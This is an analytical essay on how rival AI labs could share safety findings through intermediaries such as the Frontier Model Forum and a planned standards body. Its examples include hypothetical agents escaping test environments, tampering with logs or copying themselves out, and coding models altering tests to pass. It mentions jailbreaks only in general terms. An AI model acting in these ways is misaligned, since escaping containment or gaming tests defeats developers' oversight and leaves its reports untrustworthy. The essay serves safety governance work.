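# Trusted intermediaries for confidential exchange of AI safety information between rival developers

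## Why rivals withhold safety findings and what an intermediary can change

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They are known as frontier developers, or labs. While building and testing a model, a lab learns about the ways such models go wrong. Its staff may find a way of wording a request that defeats the safeguards, or see signs in testing that the model could help somebody build a weapon. Other labs would often want to know, because they use similar methods on similar systems. But the labs are also competitors, and sharing a finding can reveal an unreleased product, a proprietary method or an embarrassing mistake.

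A trusted intermediary is a person, body or machine that receives confidential material from rivals and passes on only what they have agreed to release. It can be an industry body, a government AI institute or an independent reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement. The best-known industry body in AI is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that the developers fund. Government institutes that test advanced models include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In some designs, the intermediary is secure hardware or a cryptographic protocol, with no person involved.

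The present channels grew out of voluntary commitments that several AI companies made in July 2023, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* reproduces the text. The companies promised to work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards, and to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for this purpose. A further round of commitments followed in September, and according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. They still had to work out how one company could disclose a damaging fact to another, and the FMF's members signed an agreement on this only in March 2025.

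### What the labs have to share

Safety findings differ in how much they help a rival and how much they give away about the lab they came from.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A rival that receives a working jailbreak can test it on its own model the same day and, if it works, block it before criminals find it. The company that shares it reveals a weakness in its own product, which it may not have finished fixing, and gives more people access to a usable attack. But a jailbreak reveals little about how the company built its model, so it is one of the easier findings to share.

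Evaluation results are the scores a model gets on tests of what it can do or how it behaves. Rivals can use them to check their own results. If a lab's model scores near zero on a test of hacking skill but a rival's model of similar strength does well, the first lab's test may have been at fault. But the lab that shares its results reveals the strength of a model it may not have released, and perhaps hints at when it will release it. If the test questions are shared with the scores, they can end up in another developer's training data, and the test is then no longer a reliable measure.

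Some results show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving real help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, or acting autonomously. Sharing such a result warns a rival that its own next model may cross the same line. It also reveals how far ahead the source is and may draw the attention of regulators. Another risk is unrelated to competition, because knowing that a model can do something dangerous, and how testers got it to, helps anyone who wants to do it.

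A training failure is a run that taught the model something its developers did not want, for instance to satisfy an automatic grader without doing the task. This is probably the most revealing kind of finding, because a lab has to describe its training method, including the grader, the tasks and the rewards, to explain what went wrong. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gave this as one reason why labs did so little joint research, since ideas, results, datasets and code are hard to separate from product plans and technical infrastructure. A rival that learns of the failure can also avoid paying for a similar run, so it benefits commercially as well as in safety.

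Near misses are events that could have done harm but did not. For example, an AI agent might start copying files out of its test environment and trip an alarm. A single lab may see only a few near misses, and a pattern can emerge only when someone compares several labs' cases. A lab that reports one risks embarrassment, creating evidence for a later lawsuit, and revealing some of its security arrangements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists disclosure of incidents and near misses among the main ways labs could collaborate, because it lets a lab learn from a mistake before repeating it.

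Developers also have reasons to withhold mitigations, which are the filters, training data and monitoring methods that reduce a danger. A rival that receives one does not have to develop it. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, point out that protective methods differ from most of what trade associations exchange because somebody has to spend money to develop them, and the other members may be tempted to wait for the result. Mitigations also lose value if they leak, because an attacker who knows how a filter works is closer to getting past it.

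### Sharing, reporting and response

Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response place quite different demands on a lab, though people often confuse them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them by timing, direction and purpose. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among labs, researchers and governments to learn before harm occurs. Incident reporting is a formal one-way notice to an authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, led in real time by the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams.

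Suppose the agent that copied files had got them out. The lab's engineers would shut the agent down and trace the files (response). If the event crossed a legal threshold, the lab would notify a regulator by the deadline (reporting). Later, it might tell other labs how the agent found the gap (sharing). Companies likewise tell different groups about a cybersecurity breach for different reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, they notify the police in the hope of an arrest and some recovery, customers so that they can watch for fraud, and other companies to help improve everyone's security. Listed companies must also disclose information that could affect investors' decisions.

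The distinction matters most for near misses. Many fall below any sensible threshold for compulsory reporting, and the Frontier Model Forum holds that voluntary channels suit them better. It also warns that if taking part in a sharing forum triggers a duty to report, companies will rationally limit what they share. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in keeping those duties narrow. But the incentive it describes is real, because a lawyer who expects a confidential note to become a regulatory filing will advise against writing it.

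### Why a finding is hard to trade

A lab could in principle swap its findings for others of equal value, but such bargains tend to fail because of Arrow's information paradox. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then the purchaser has it for free. A lab that offers a jailbreak cannot prove that it works without showing it, and once it has, the other lab no longer needs to give anything in return.

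The law helps only in part. Arrow observed that it is very hard to define a piece of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones, that any productive use of it reveals some of it, and that employees take it with them when they change jobs. A buyer who cannot inspect information before buying it may judge it by what similar information has been worth in the past. A lab that had received three reports of little value would then expect the same of a fourth, and offer little for it even if it described the most serious failure of the year.

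The parties also cannot undo a disclosure. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) notes that nobody can "unshare" knowledge. A non-disclosure agreement may give the injured lab a claim for damages, but the rival's engineers still know what they learned. *NDAI Agreements* (2025), a paper by Stephenson and colleagues on selling inventions, proposes a technical solution. Seller and buyer each hand the negotiation to an AI agent inside tamper-proof hardware. The agents can examine the invention there, and the hardware releases it only together with a commitment to pay. In the paper's theoretical model, this can remove the problem completely for inventions up to a certain value, and above that value partial disclosure is still better than none.

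Leppälä (2013) disputes Arrow's version of the paradox in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, arguing that a buyer can often tell beforehand whether information is relevant. The buyer is still unsure whether the seller was capable of finding it out and will disclose it honestly. This seems right for many safety findings. Any lab can recognise "a method that makes coding agents ignore their instructions" as relevant, and the description gives away almost nothing. If Leppälä is right, buyers lack somebody who can vouch for the seller, and an intermediary could do that.

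Even when sellers are honest, a fair swap requires a common measure of value. Zeckhauser (1996), in *The challenge of contracting for technological information*, notes that technological information is difficult to count and value, and that different parties often pay different prices for it. Developers have no agreed way to compare the value of information about a jailbreak with that of information about a training failure.

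Arrow also argued in favour of sharing information that already exists, because copying it costs almost nothing and society does best if everyone has it free. But free distribution gives nobody a reason to produce new information. This problem is mild for jailbreaks, because labs have to look for them anyway to protect their own products, but more serious for mitigations that take a year of research.

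### An example with three labs

This example uses invented numbers to show how these incentives interact. Three labs hold one finding each. A finding is worth 4 to each rival that receives it, but a lab that hands its finding over directly loses 5 through lost advantage, legal exposure and the risk of leaks.

If all three labs share, each receives two findings, worth 8, and loses 5 by sharing its own, which leaves it with 3. If only one lab withholds, it still receives 8 and loses nothing, while the other two each receive one finding and end with 4 − 5 = −1. Whatever its rivals do, a lab is 5 better off withholding. So all three withhold, and each gets 0 instead of 3.

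Now an intermediary sanitises the findings, removing details that identify the source or reveal proprietary methods. This makes each finding less useful, so it is worth 3 to each recipient, but it also reduces the sharer's loss to 1. If every lab shares, each gets 6 − 1 = 5, which is better than before, but a free-rider still gets 6.

The intermediary then adds a reciprocity rule that only labs that contribute to the pool may draw on it. A lab now gets 0 if it withholds and 5 if it contributes alongside its rivals, so it does better by contributing.

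| Arrangement | Each lab, if all share | A lab that withholds while two share | Each of the two that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sharing | 3 | 8 | −1 |
| Sanitised | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Sanitised, with reciprocity rule | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Same rule, but one lab makes a token contribution | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The last row shows the rule's weak point. A lab can satisfy the rule by submitting something worthless, at no loss to itself, and receive the same 6 that a free-rider got without the rule. If all three labs do this, the pool contains nothing useful, yet each lab can truthfully announce that it takes part.

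Trust remains a problem, because a lab that contributes while its rivals stay out loses 1 and receives nothing. An empty pool is therefore as stable as a full one. Suppose a lab believes with probability *p* that both rivals will contribute, and that otherwise neither will. Contributing is then worth 5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 1, against 0 for staying out, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/6. With a reciprocity rule but no sanitising, contributing would be worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 5, and *p* would have to exceed 5/8. On these numbers, sanitising raises everyone's payoff and, more usefully, lets a pool start among companies that hardly trust one another.

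The example leaves out the public and the harm that one lab's accident does to the others. If the rule shuts out a lab that then suffers a failure the pool could have prevented, the contributors may also be harmed, through new restrictions or a general loss of confidence in AI. A strict reciprocity rule therefore seems a poor fit for urgent warnings, even if it works for routine exchange.

### Five jobs for an intermediary

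An intermediary that wants to change these payoffs has five possible jobs: screening, sanitising, aggregating, enforcing reciprocity and limiting use.

Screening means checking that a finding is genuine, new and useful before it enters the pool. It guards against token contributions and avoids Arrow's paradox, since an intermediary with no model of its own can inspect a finding without gaining a commercial advantage from it. Screening takes skill, because someone has to reproduce the jailbreak or judge whether a report of a training failure contains anything new to the field. An intermediary with a small technical staff will probably let weak material through.

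Sanitising works better for some kinds of finding than for others. A jailbreak is nearly as useful to other labs once the source's name is removed. With a training failure, the details that reveal the method are often the ones a rival needs to avoid the mistake. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that sanitising such a finding cut its value to 1 for each recipient, but cut the harm to the lab that shares it only to 3. If every lab shared, each would gain 2 from the others' findings and lose 3 by sharing its own, for a net loss of 1. No reciprocity rule can make that exchange worthwhile, because each lab is better off if none of them share.

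An intermediary can aggregate several reports into one statement, such as "three members have seen agents tamper with their own logs". This hides who reported what, though less well when there are fewer members. It can also add value that the three-lab example ignores, because several reports together may point to a shared cause when each event alone looks like bad luck. This is most useful for near misses.

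An intermediary can enforce reciprocity partly by recording what each lab has contributed and closing the pool to labs that have contributed nothing. It can also hold every contribution until all have arrived, so that no lab risks being the only one to contribute. Each lab still takes the risk of trusting the intermediary with its material.

Limiting use addresses the risk that a rival might build on what the sharer discloses. Members sign terms that restrict shared information to safety and security work, as the FMF's members do. Such terms are hard to enforce, for the reasons Arrow gave. An engineer who has read why a competitor's training run failed cannot set that knowledge aside when planning the next one, and an outsider would struggle to show how it was used.

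Using an intermediary concentrates sensitive material in one place. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, describe two incidents involving CERT, a US government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws. In January 2003, the security firm Next Generation Software Services accused CERT of passing its findings to third parties, including potential competitors, and cut ties with the centre. In the other incident, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents on a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list. A lab considering an intermediary has to count this risk against sharing, and the figure of 1 in the example may be optimistic.

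Felstead also thinks intermediaries have limits. In his view, a body such as the FMF can coordinate on broad principles and handle some information sharing, but labs that deal with each other directly can exchange expertise hands-on and make binding commitments. Fear of antitrust law may deter labs from working together this way.

### How the example compares with economic research

Gordon and colleagues modelled the same dilemma for computer security, with two firms. Firm *i* spends an amount *x<sub>i</sub>* on security and shares a fraction *θ<sub>i</sub>* of what it learns. Its chance of a breach, *P<sub>i</sub>*, falls with its own spending and with what it receives from its partner, *θ<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*. A breach costs it *L<sub>i</sub>*. It chooses its spending to minimise

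*P<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *θ<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*) · *L<sub>i</sub>* + *x<sub>i</sub>*.

When an outside body can compel the firms to share, both save money. In one numerical example, they spend 10 and 8 without sharing, but just under 7 and a little over 6 with partial sharing, and are exactly as secure in both cases.

When each firm decides for itself how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. This matches the first row of the example, but for a different reason. In this model, disclosure leaks no secrets and gives rivals no advantage, but when one firm shares more, its partner spends less on security and so has less to share in return. Only some form of enforcement would help, because sanitising reduces the direct harm of disclosure, and this model has none.

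Sharing may also weaken the incentive to produce findings, which the three-lab example takes as given. In their model, Gordon and colleagues show that members of a sharing scheme tend to spend less on security than would be best for the group. They construct a case in which sharing leaves a firm slightly less safe, with its chance of a breach rising from about 0.185% to 0.194% as it cuts its own spending. A lab that expects its rivals to find jailbreaks might likewise shrink its own testing team.

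The proposed remedy is to charge each firm for the losses its partners actually suffer, and to pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved well. Each firm then bears the full effect of its choices. To set these amounts, the intermediary would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk. No one can put such figures on AI accidents. An intermediary can run a reciprocity rule, although it is much cruder.

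Gal-Or and Ghose reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms sell competing products, choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. Sharing can lose the firms money through leaks, but it can also raise demand, because customers have more confidence in both firms when they know the two cooperate on security. When sharing does raise demand, sharing by one firm leads the other to share more and invest more. The firms are more inclined to share when their products are closer substitutes, because sharing softens price competition, though a competition authority might object to that effect. They still don't share everything, because the model assumes that leaks would then become too costly.

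The two papers disagree about whether rivals will share unprompted, and the answer depends on how customers react to a failure. If a serious failure at one lab would put people off AI products in general, each lab gains from its rivals' safety, and Gal-Or and Ghose's reasoning applies. If customers would move to another lab instead, that reasoning fails, because sharing in their model drops to zero when the effect on demand is negative. Gordon and colleagues exclude that possibility by assumption, but they acknowledge that a firm that profits from its rival's breach has reason to keep quiet. Customers can often switch easily between AI models, so the pessimistic case is hard to dismiss.

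In a variant of Gal-Or and Ghose's model, security costs rise with sales volume. A firm that shares information then lowers its competitor's operating costs, which weakens its incentive to share. This variant also looks relevant to mitigations, because filters that check every request to an AI model cost more to run as usage grows.

Both papers are theoretical. The little evidence that Gordon and colleagues cite tends to support their argument. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company had notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it had notified one of the industry pools that the US government had encouraged.

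Askell and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, supply a more general test. They were concerned with whether AI companies would keep up their spending on safety while racing one another, but their condition carries over to sharing. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both sides cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it lets the other side down, and *d* when neither cooperates. With probability *p* that the other side cooperates, cooperating pays if

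*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b* > *p* · *c* + (1 − *p*) · *d*.

For the sanitised pool with its reciprocity rule (*a* = 5, *b* = −1, *c* = 0, *d* = 0), the formula again gives a threshold of 1/6. Sanitising and limits on use reduce the harm of cooperating alone (*b*), aggregating raises the value of cooperating together (*a*), and a reciprocity rule lowers the reward for withholding while others share (*c*). Screening raises *p*, because a lab that knows the intermediary turns away token contributions has more reason to expect real ones. An intermediary has less influence over *d*, which depends on how bad the labs think it would be if nobody shared.

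Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the framework oversimplifies. Cooperation comes in degrees, and it may be unclear whether a company is keeping its side of an agreement, as when it makes only a token contribution. They expect repeated dealings to make cooperation easier than a single round would suggest, and they recommend that companies increase openness step by step, so that neither side has much to gain by backing out. For safety findings, that would mean starting with jailbreaks, where a company loses little if others don't reciprocate, and seeing who contributes before anyone has to share a training failure.

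## Industry bodies: the Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority

The Frontier Model Forum started with findings that a lab would lose little by disclosing. Its early briefings covered jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. According to the Forum, members have since exchanged more sensitive material in confidence. Almost everything known about this exchange comes from the Forum, which describes the rules in some detail but the results only in general terms.

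### Who belongs to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, listed the same six members in June 2026 when he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The list does not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the Canadian company Cohere or any Chinese developer.

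The Forum has registered under section 501(c)(6), the part of the US tax code for business associations, and has a policy against lobbying. By the time of the testimony it had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) sets three conditions for joining. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have a documented record of safety work and "clear intentions to contribute to the FMF". This last condition is the closest the Forum's public documents come to a reciprocity rule, but it concerns only a member's general intentions toward the Forum. None of those documents makes access to shared findings depend on what a member has contributed.

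Several of the member company executives listed in the annual report work in policy, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and Meta's director of AI policy and governance. They probably wouldn't be the ones to reproduce a jailbreak, so the companies' technical teams presumably share findings through a separate channel.

### From one lab to another

If a tester at a member company finds a jailbreak that gets its model to help with a biological weapon, the company may submit it under the sharing agreement, which all six members have signed. The company can presumably also withhold it, since Meserole (2026) calls the document a "voluntary information sharing side agreement".

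The finding has to fit one of three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. Jailbreaks belong here, as does data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A report might name a likely attacker or describe a method of attack.
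- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous action by the model.

The tester's jailbreak is a vulnerability, and the help with weapons that it unlocks may also count as a capability of concern. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this narrow scope keeps the exchange useful. With a vague mandate, it says, participants receive too many reports without context, and important reports get lost because nobody is responsible for receiving them.

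Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum can share an attack itself as well as a description of it, since *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions "artifacts" related to jailbreaks among the things they may share. The Forum says its legal and technical infrastructure for the exchange keeps the material confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law.

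There is little public information about what happens next. The Forum might send the jailbreak to all five other members or let the source choose among them. Its staff might test the attack first or pass it on unchecked. They might remove the source's name, though a recipient with only five possible senders could often guess it. The Forum says it aims to connect the teams working directly on technical solutions. Of the five jobs an intermediary can do, the Forum documents only limiting how information is used in any detail, and its three categories amount to a light form of screening.

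The rival that receives the jailbreak may use it for nine purposes, which the Forum published in its May 2026 issue brief:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve systems that detect threats, and profile attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change safety practices in development, for example by generating synthetic training data to close a known safety gap |
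| Incident response | Plan procedures and countermeasures for a specific threat in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including simulated attacks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Do research that promotes responsible development and makes independent evaluation possible |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
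| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

So the rival could try the jailbreak on its own model, train the model to refuse such requests, and watch for similar requests from its users. Nothing on the list would allow the rival to show the jailbreak to a customer choosing between the two companies, or to study it for clues to how the other company's model works.

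### What the limits on use achieve

Limits on use make sharing less risky for the company that discloses. Its lawyers can approve a submission more easily if a rival that misuses it would be breaking an agreement. The limits also support the argument that the exchange serves safety and does not coordinate the members' business plans, which matters under antitrust law. And they give engineers at the receiving company a clear rule, which most will probably follow if their employer tells them to. An employer that wants to keep receiving findings has a reason to tell them.

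The limits work best where a recipient has little to gain by breaking them. A jailbreak is useful mainly for defence, so the member that shares it need not worry much about how the recipient uses it. A capability finding is a harder case. For example, a member might report that its unreleased model can carry out a long cyberattack unaided, and that the ability appeared after a certain kind of training. A rival's evaluation team designs a test, as the terms allow, and a month later someone from that team recommends that kind of training at a meeting about the rival's next model.

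If the source later saw that its rival had made the same advance, it would struggle to prove that the rival had used its information. The rival could point to its own experiments, published research or a recent hire, and it might be telling the truth, because labs that use similar methods often reach similar results.

The limits of some permitted uses are also unclear. Training data that closes a safety gap may make a model better at following instructions in general, which customers pay for. Six of the nine entries contain an express restriction, such as "for safety and security purposes only", but the entries for model development and safety research, which are closest to a lab's commercial work, contain none.

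An intermediary could catch more misuse by recording who has read each item, or by giving each recipient a slightly different version so that a leaked copy would reveal its source. The Forum has not said whether it does either. These methods would catch leaked documents more readily than borrowed ideas. The risk of losing the trust of five companies whose warnings it may need is more likely to deter a member from cheating than the risk of being caught by these methods.

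### The record since 2025

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to establish trusted ways of sharing safety information among companies and governments. Reaching an agreement took 20 months. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) explains part of the delay. Over the preceding year, the Forum had worked with its members' experts and lawyers to define what the companies could share and to set up legal protections.

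The announcement also describes preliminary briefings on several jailbreaking vulnerabilities published by Anthropic and threat intelligence reports published by OpenAI. The Forum shared the main lessons with members and helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other firms. These briefings show that the Forum could reach the right people at rival companies, but they are weak evidence that a company would share a secret, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already chosen to publish the work.

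In its February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reports that members "have successfully shared the covered information", including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". The word "repositories" suggests collections of attacks, which would be much more useful to a rival's testers than a summary of published work. The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm. These resources include guidance on what models should output in biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for testing them.

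In the same update, the Forum said it intended to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. By May, it was still "working to expand this model" and described the sharing so far as a pilot among its six members. It named no outside participants. It wrote that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gave no examples.

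According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies were sharing information through the Forum in April 2026 to detect adversarial distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another company's model in breach of that company's terms of service. Meserole's safety concern is that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* also cites an estimate by US authorities that the practice costs American labs billions of dollars in revenue each year.

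In this case the members' commercial interests coincide. A lab that warns its rivals about an outsider copying its models admits no failure of its own and reveals little about its methods. Pooling also helps because the evidence is scattered among many companies. The episode suggests that the channel can work when sharing suits everyone, but it is much weaker evidence that a lab would share findings that would embarrass it.

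Meserole told a House subcommittee on 4 June that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" just to discuss how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) lists Meserole as a witness. His written testimony urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that trusted relationships already exist and that new institutions take time to set up. He asked for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to government agencies might become public. He also wanted channels to focus on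 information that recipients can act on, because a growing volume of technical material could bury the most important warnings. His preference is unsurprising, since the Forum runs one of the channels he wanted to strengthen, but his argument about trust has some force because the companies needed years to reach even the present arrangement.

### What the Forum has not disclosed

The Forum has not published the text of the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether a source may choose who receives its information, how long recipients must keep it confidential, or whether a company that leaves must delete what it has received. They also cannot check how the agreement defines the three categories, beyond the short descriptions on the Forum's website.

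The Forum has also not said how many items its members have shared. Outsiders can't tell whether members have exchanged a handful of jailbreaks or thousands, or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of recent submissions could help attackers, and a count for each member might reveal which company was having trouble. But an annual total for each category would carry neither risk and would show whether members share capability findings through the channel at all.

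Response times are also unknown. A warning about a jailbreak is less useful once criminals have found the jailbreak themselves, which can happen quickly. The Forum's description of itself is consistent with both warnings sent on the day of discovery and warnings delayed by three weeks of legal review.

The Forum also has not announced any penalty for a member that withholds a serious finding while using the other members' findings. If the agreement is voluntary in the ordinary sense, there may be none. The members would then face the free-rider problem from the three-lab example, although the same six companies' repeated dealings with one another would ease it, as would any sanitising and limits on use that the Forum applies.

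The main evidence that the channel has improved safety therefore comes from the Forum, which its members fund. The Forum's account is plausible because most of its examples are findings that a lab can share without losing much, but outsiders have no way to check it.

### Training failures and alignment findings

The three categories fit some safety findings much better than others. For example, a lab that rewards a coding model for passing automated tests might discover that the model has learned to alter the tests. Other labs train their models in similar ways and would want to know.

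This finding could count as a vulnerability, because the definition covers weaknesses that compromise a model's intended functionality. But every example the Forum gives involves someone attacking the model or trying to get around its safeguards, whereas the developer's own training caused this fault. The finding is not a threat, because no attacker was involved.

An alignment finding might count as a capability of concern if the lab described it as an ability. The Forum's examples include model autonomy, so evidence that a model could copy itself to an outside server would presumably qualify. But alignment research, which studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, is often about what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A lab may have known for a year that its model can deceive people, and only now have learned that it does so unprompted, and under what conditions.

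The list of permitted uses is better suited to reports of training failures. A member that received one could use it for safety research or to change its own development practices. So the agreement seems to allow members to share such findings without encouraging them to. None of the Forum's published examples of what members have shared is a finding of this kind. The March 2025 announcement and the February 2026 update both emphasize weapons and cyberattacks instead.

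The Forum holds that voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reporting, yet none of its own information-sharing categories covers events themselves. If an agent almost escaped from its test environment, the lab could report the gap the agent had found, but the other members would not learn how often agents look for such gaps or how close this agent came to escaping.

Members may read the categories broadly. The Forum lists "enhanced safety protocols" among the things members have shared, although these are a mitigation and no category mentions mitigations. Perhaps companies attach a fix when they report a flaw. They could share training failures the same way, and a cautious lawyer would more easily approve this if a fourth category covered unintended behaviour that arises in training. The larger obstacle is how much such a report would reveal to a rival, which a new category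 would not reduce.

### A Standards Authority on the FINRA model

Three months after Meserole advised Congress against starting new institutions for sharing, it emerged that three Forum members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Authority would set rules for companies to follow, whereas the Forum's channel passes findings between them.

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed a US body that would examine the strongest models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power.

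The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with the other two for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he saw no need for an antitrust waiver. OpenAI thus sounded more confident about the law than the Forum had in June.

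The companies modeled the planned Standards Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is funded largely by fees from the firms it supervises. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. These powers are effective because the law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA, approves most of its rules, and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

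The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the three companies were going ahead with the planned Standards Authority without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that they originally wanted federal oversight. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The president had dismissed warnings about the dangers of AI as a hoax. The Authority's name is tentative, and as of early December 2026 it still appears to be a plan.

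Stan lists three proposed roles for the Authority: setting standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Each would affect what rivals can learn from one another.

Common testing standards would make evaluation results easier to compare. At present, a lab that learns a rival's score on a hacking test may not know whether the two companies ran the test the same way. If both followed one standard, the recipient could learn more from the score alone, and the source could leave out some of the explanation that might reveal its methods.

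The effect of incident standards depends on where the reports would go, which the companies have not made public. If the Authority collected them, it would become an intermediary and could look for patterns in near misses that the Forum's categories do not cover. But labs might also become less candid with the Forum, because a lab that told it about a near miss in confidence might then have to file a formal report with the Authority. The Forum has warned that legal reporting duties could have this effect, and a private rulebook with real penalties could too.

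Certification could help companies agree on outsiders to trust with confidential material. It also raises the question of who chooses the watchdogs, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asks in its headline. If the three founders control the body that certifies auditors, an auditor that gives one of them a damning report may worry about losing its certificate. An independent board would reduce this risk. The companies have considered several well-known figures for chief executive, but the reports do not explain who would appoint the board or could dismiss it.

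### Critics of the plan

Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam. Both were speaking about self-regulation in general, but their objection applies especially to the Authority, whose enforcement powers nobody has yet described. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business, whereas a developer that left the Authority could keep training and selling models unless its customers, its insurers or the law required membership.

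Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has the opposite worry. In a blog post on 13 September he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies deciding what they should be and who may take part. His company competes with all three founders, so he has an interest of his own. But the danger is real, because a testing standard that costs millions of dollars to meet would be a minor expense for Google and could keep a small developer out of the market.

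Government oversight would partly answer both objections. A public agency could reject rules that were too lenient toward the founders and hear complaints from smaller companies about rules that shut them out. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA in this way. The three companies' first plan included federal oversight, which they appear to have dropped because they could not get it, so the present design may reflect politics in Washington more than the companies' preferences.

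The plan has also divided the Forum's members. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against it. The reports do not name Amazon or Microsoft among the founders. Unless Meta, Amazon or Microsoft joins, the Authority would begin with only half of the companies that share findings through the Forum.

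## Government AI institutes as a hub between developers

A government AI institute makes its own findings by testing models from several companies, whereas the Frontier Model Forum can pass on only what its members submit. A lab can test only its rivals' released products, but an institute can often test unreleased models and versions with the safeguards removed. It may therefore be the only body that knows how different companies' newest models behave on the same test.

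The two institutes with the closest ties to frontier developers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI was originally called the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 its name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

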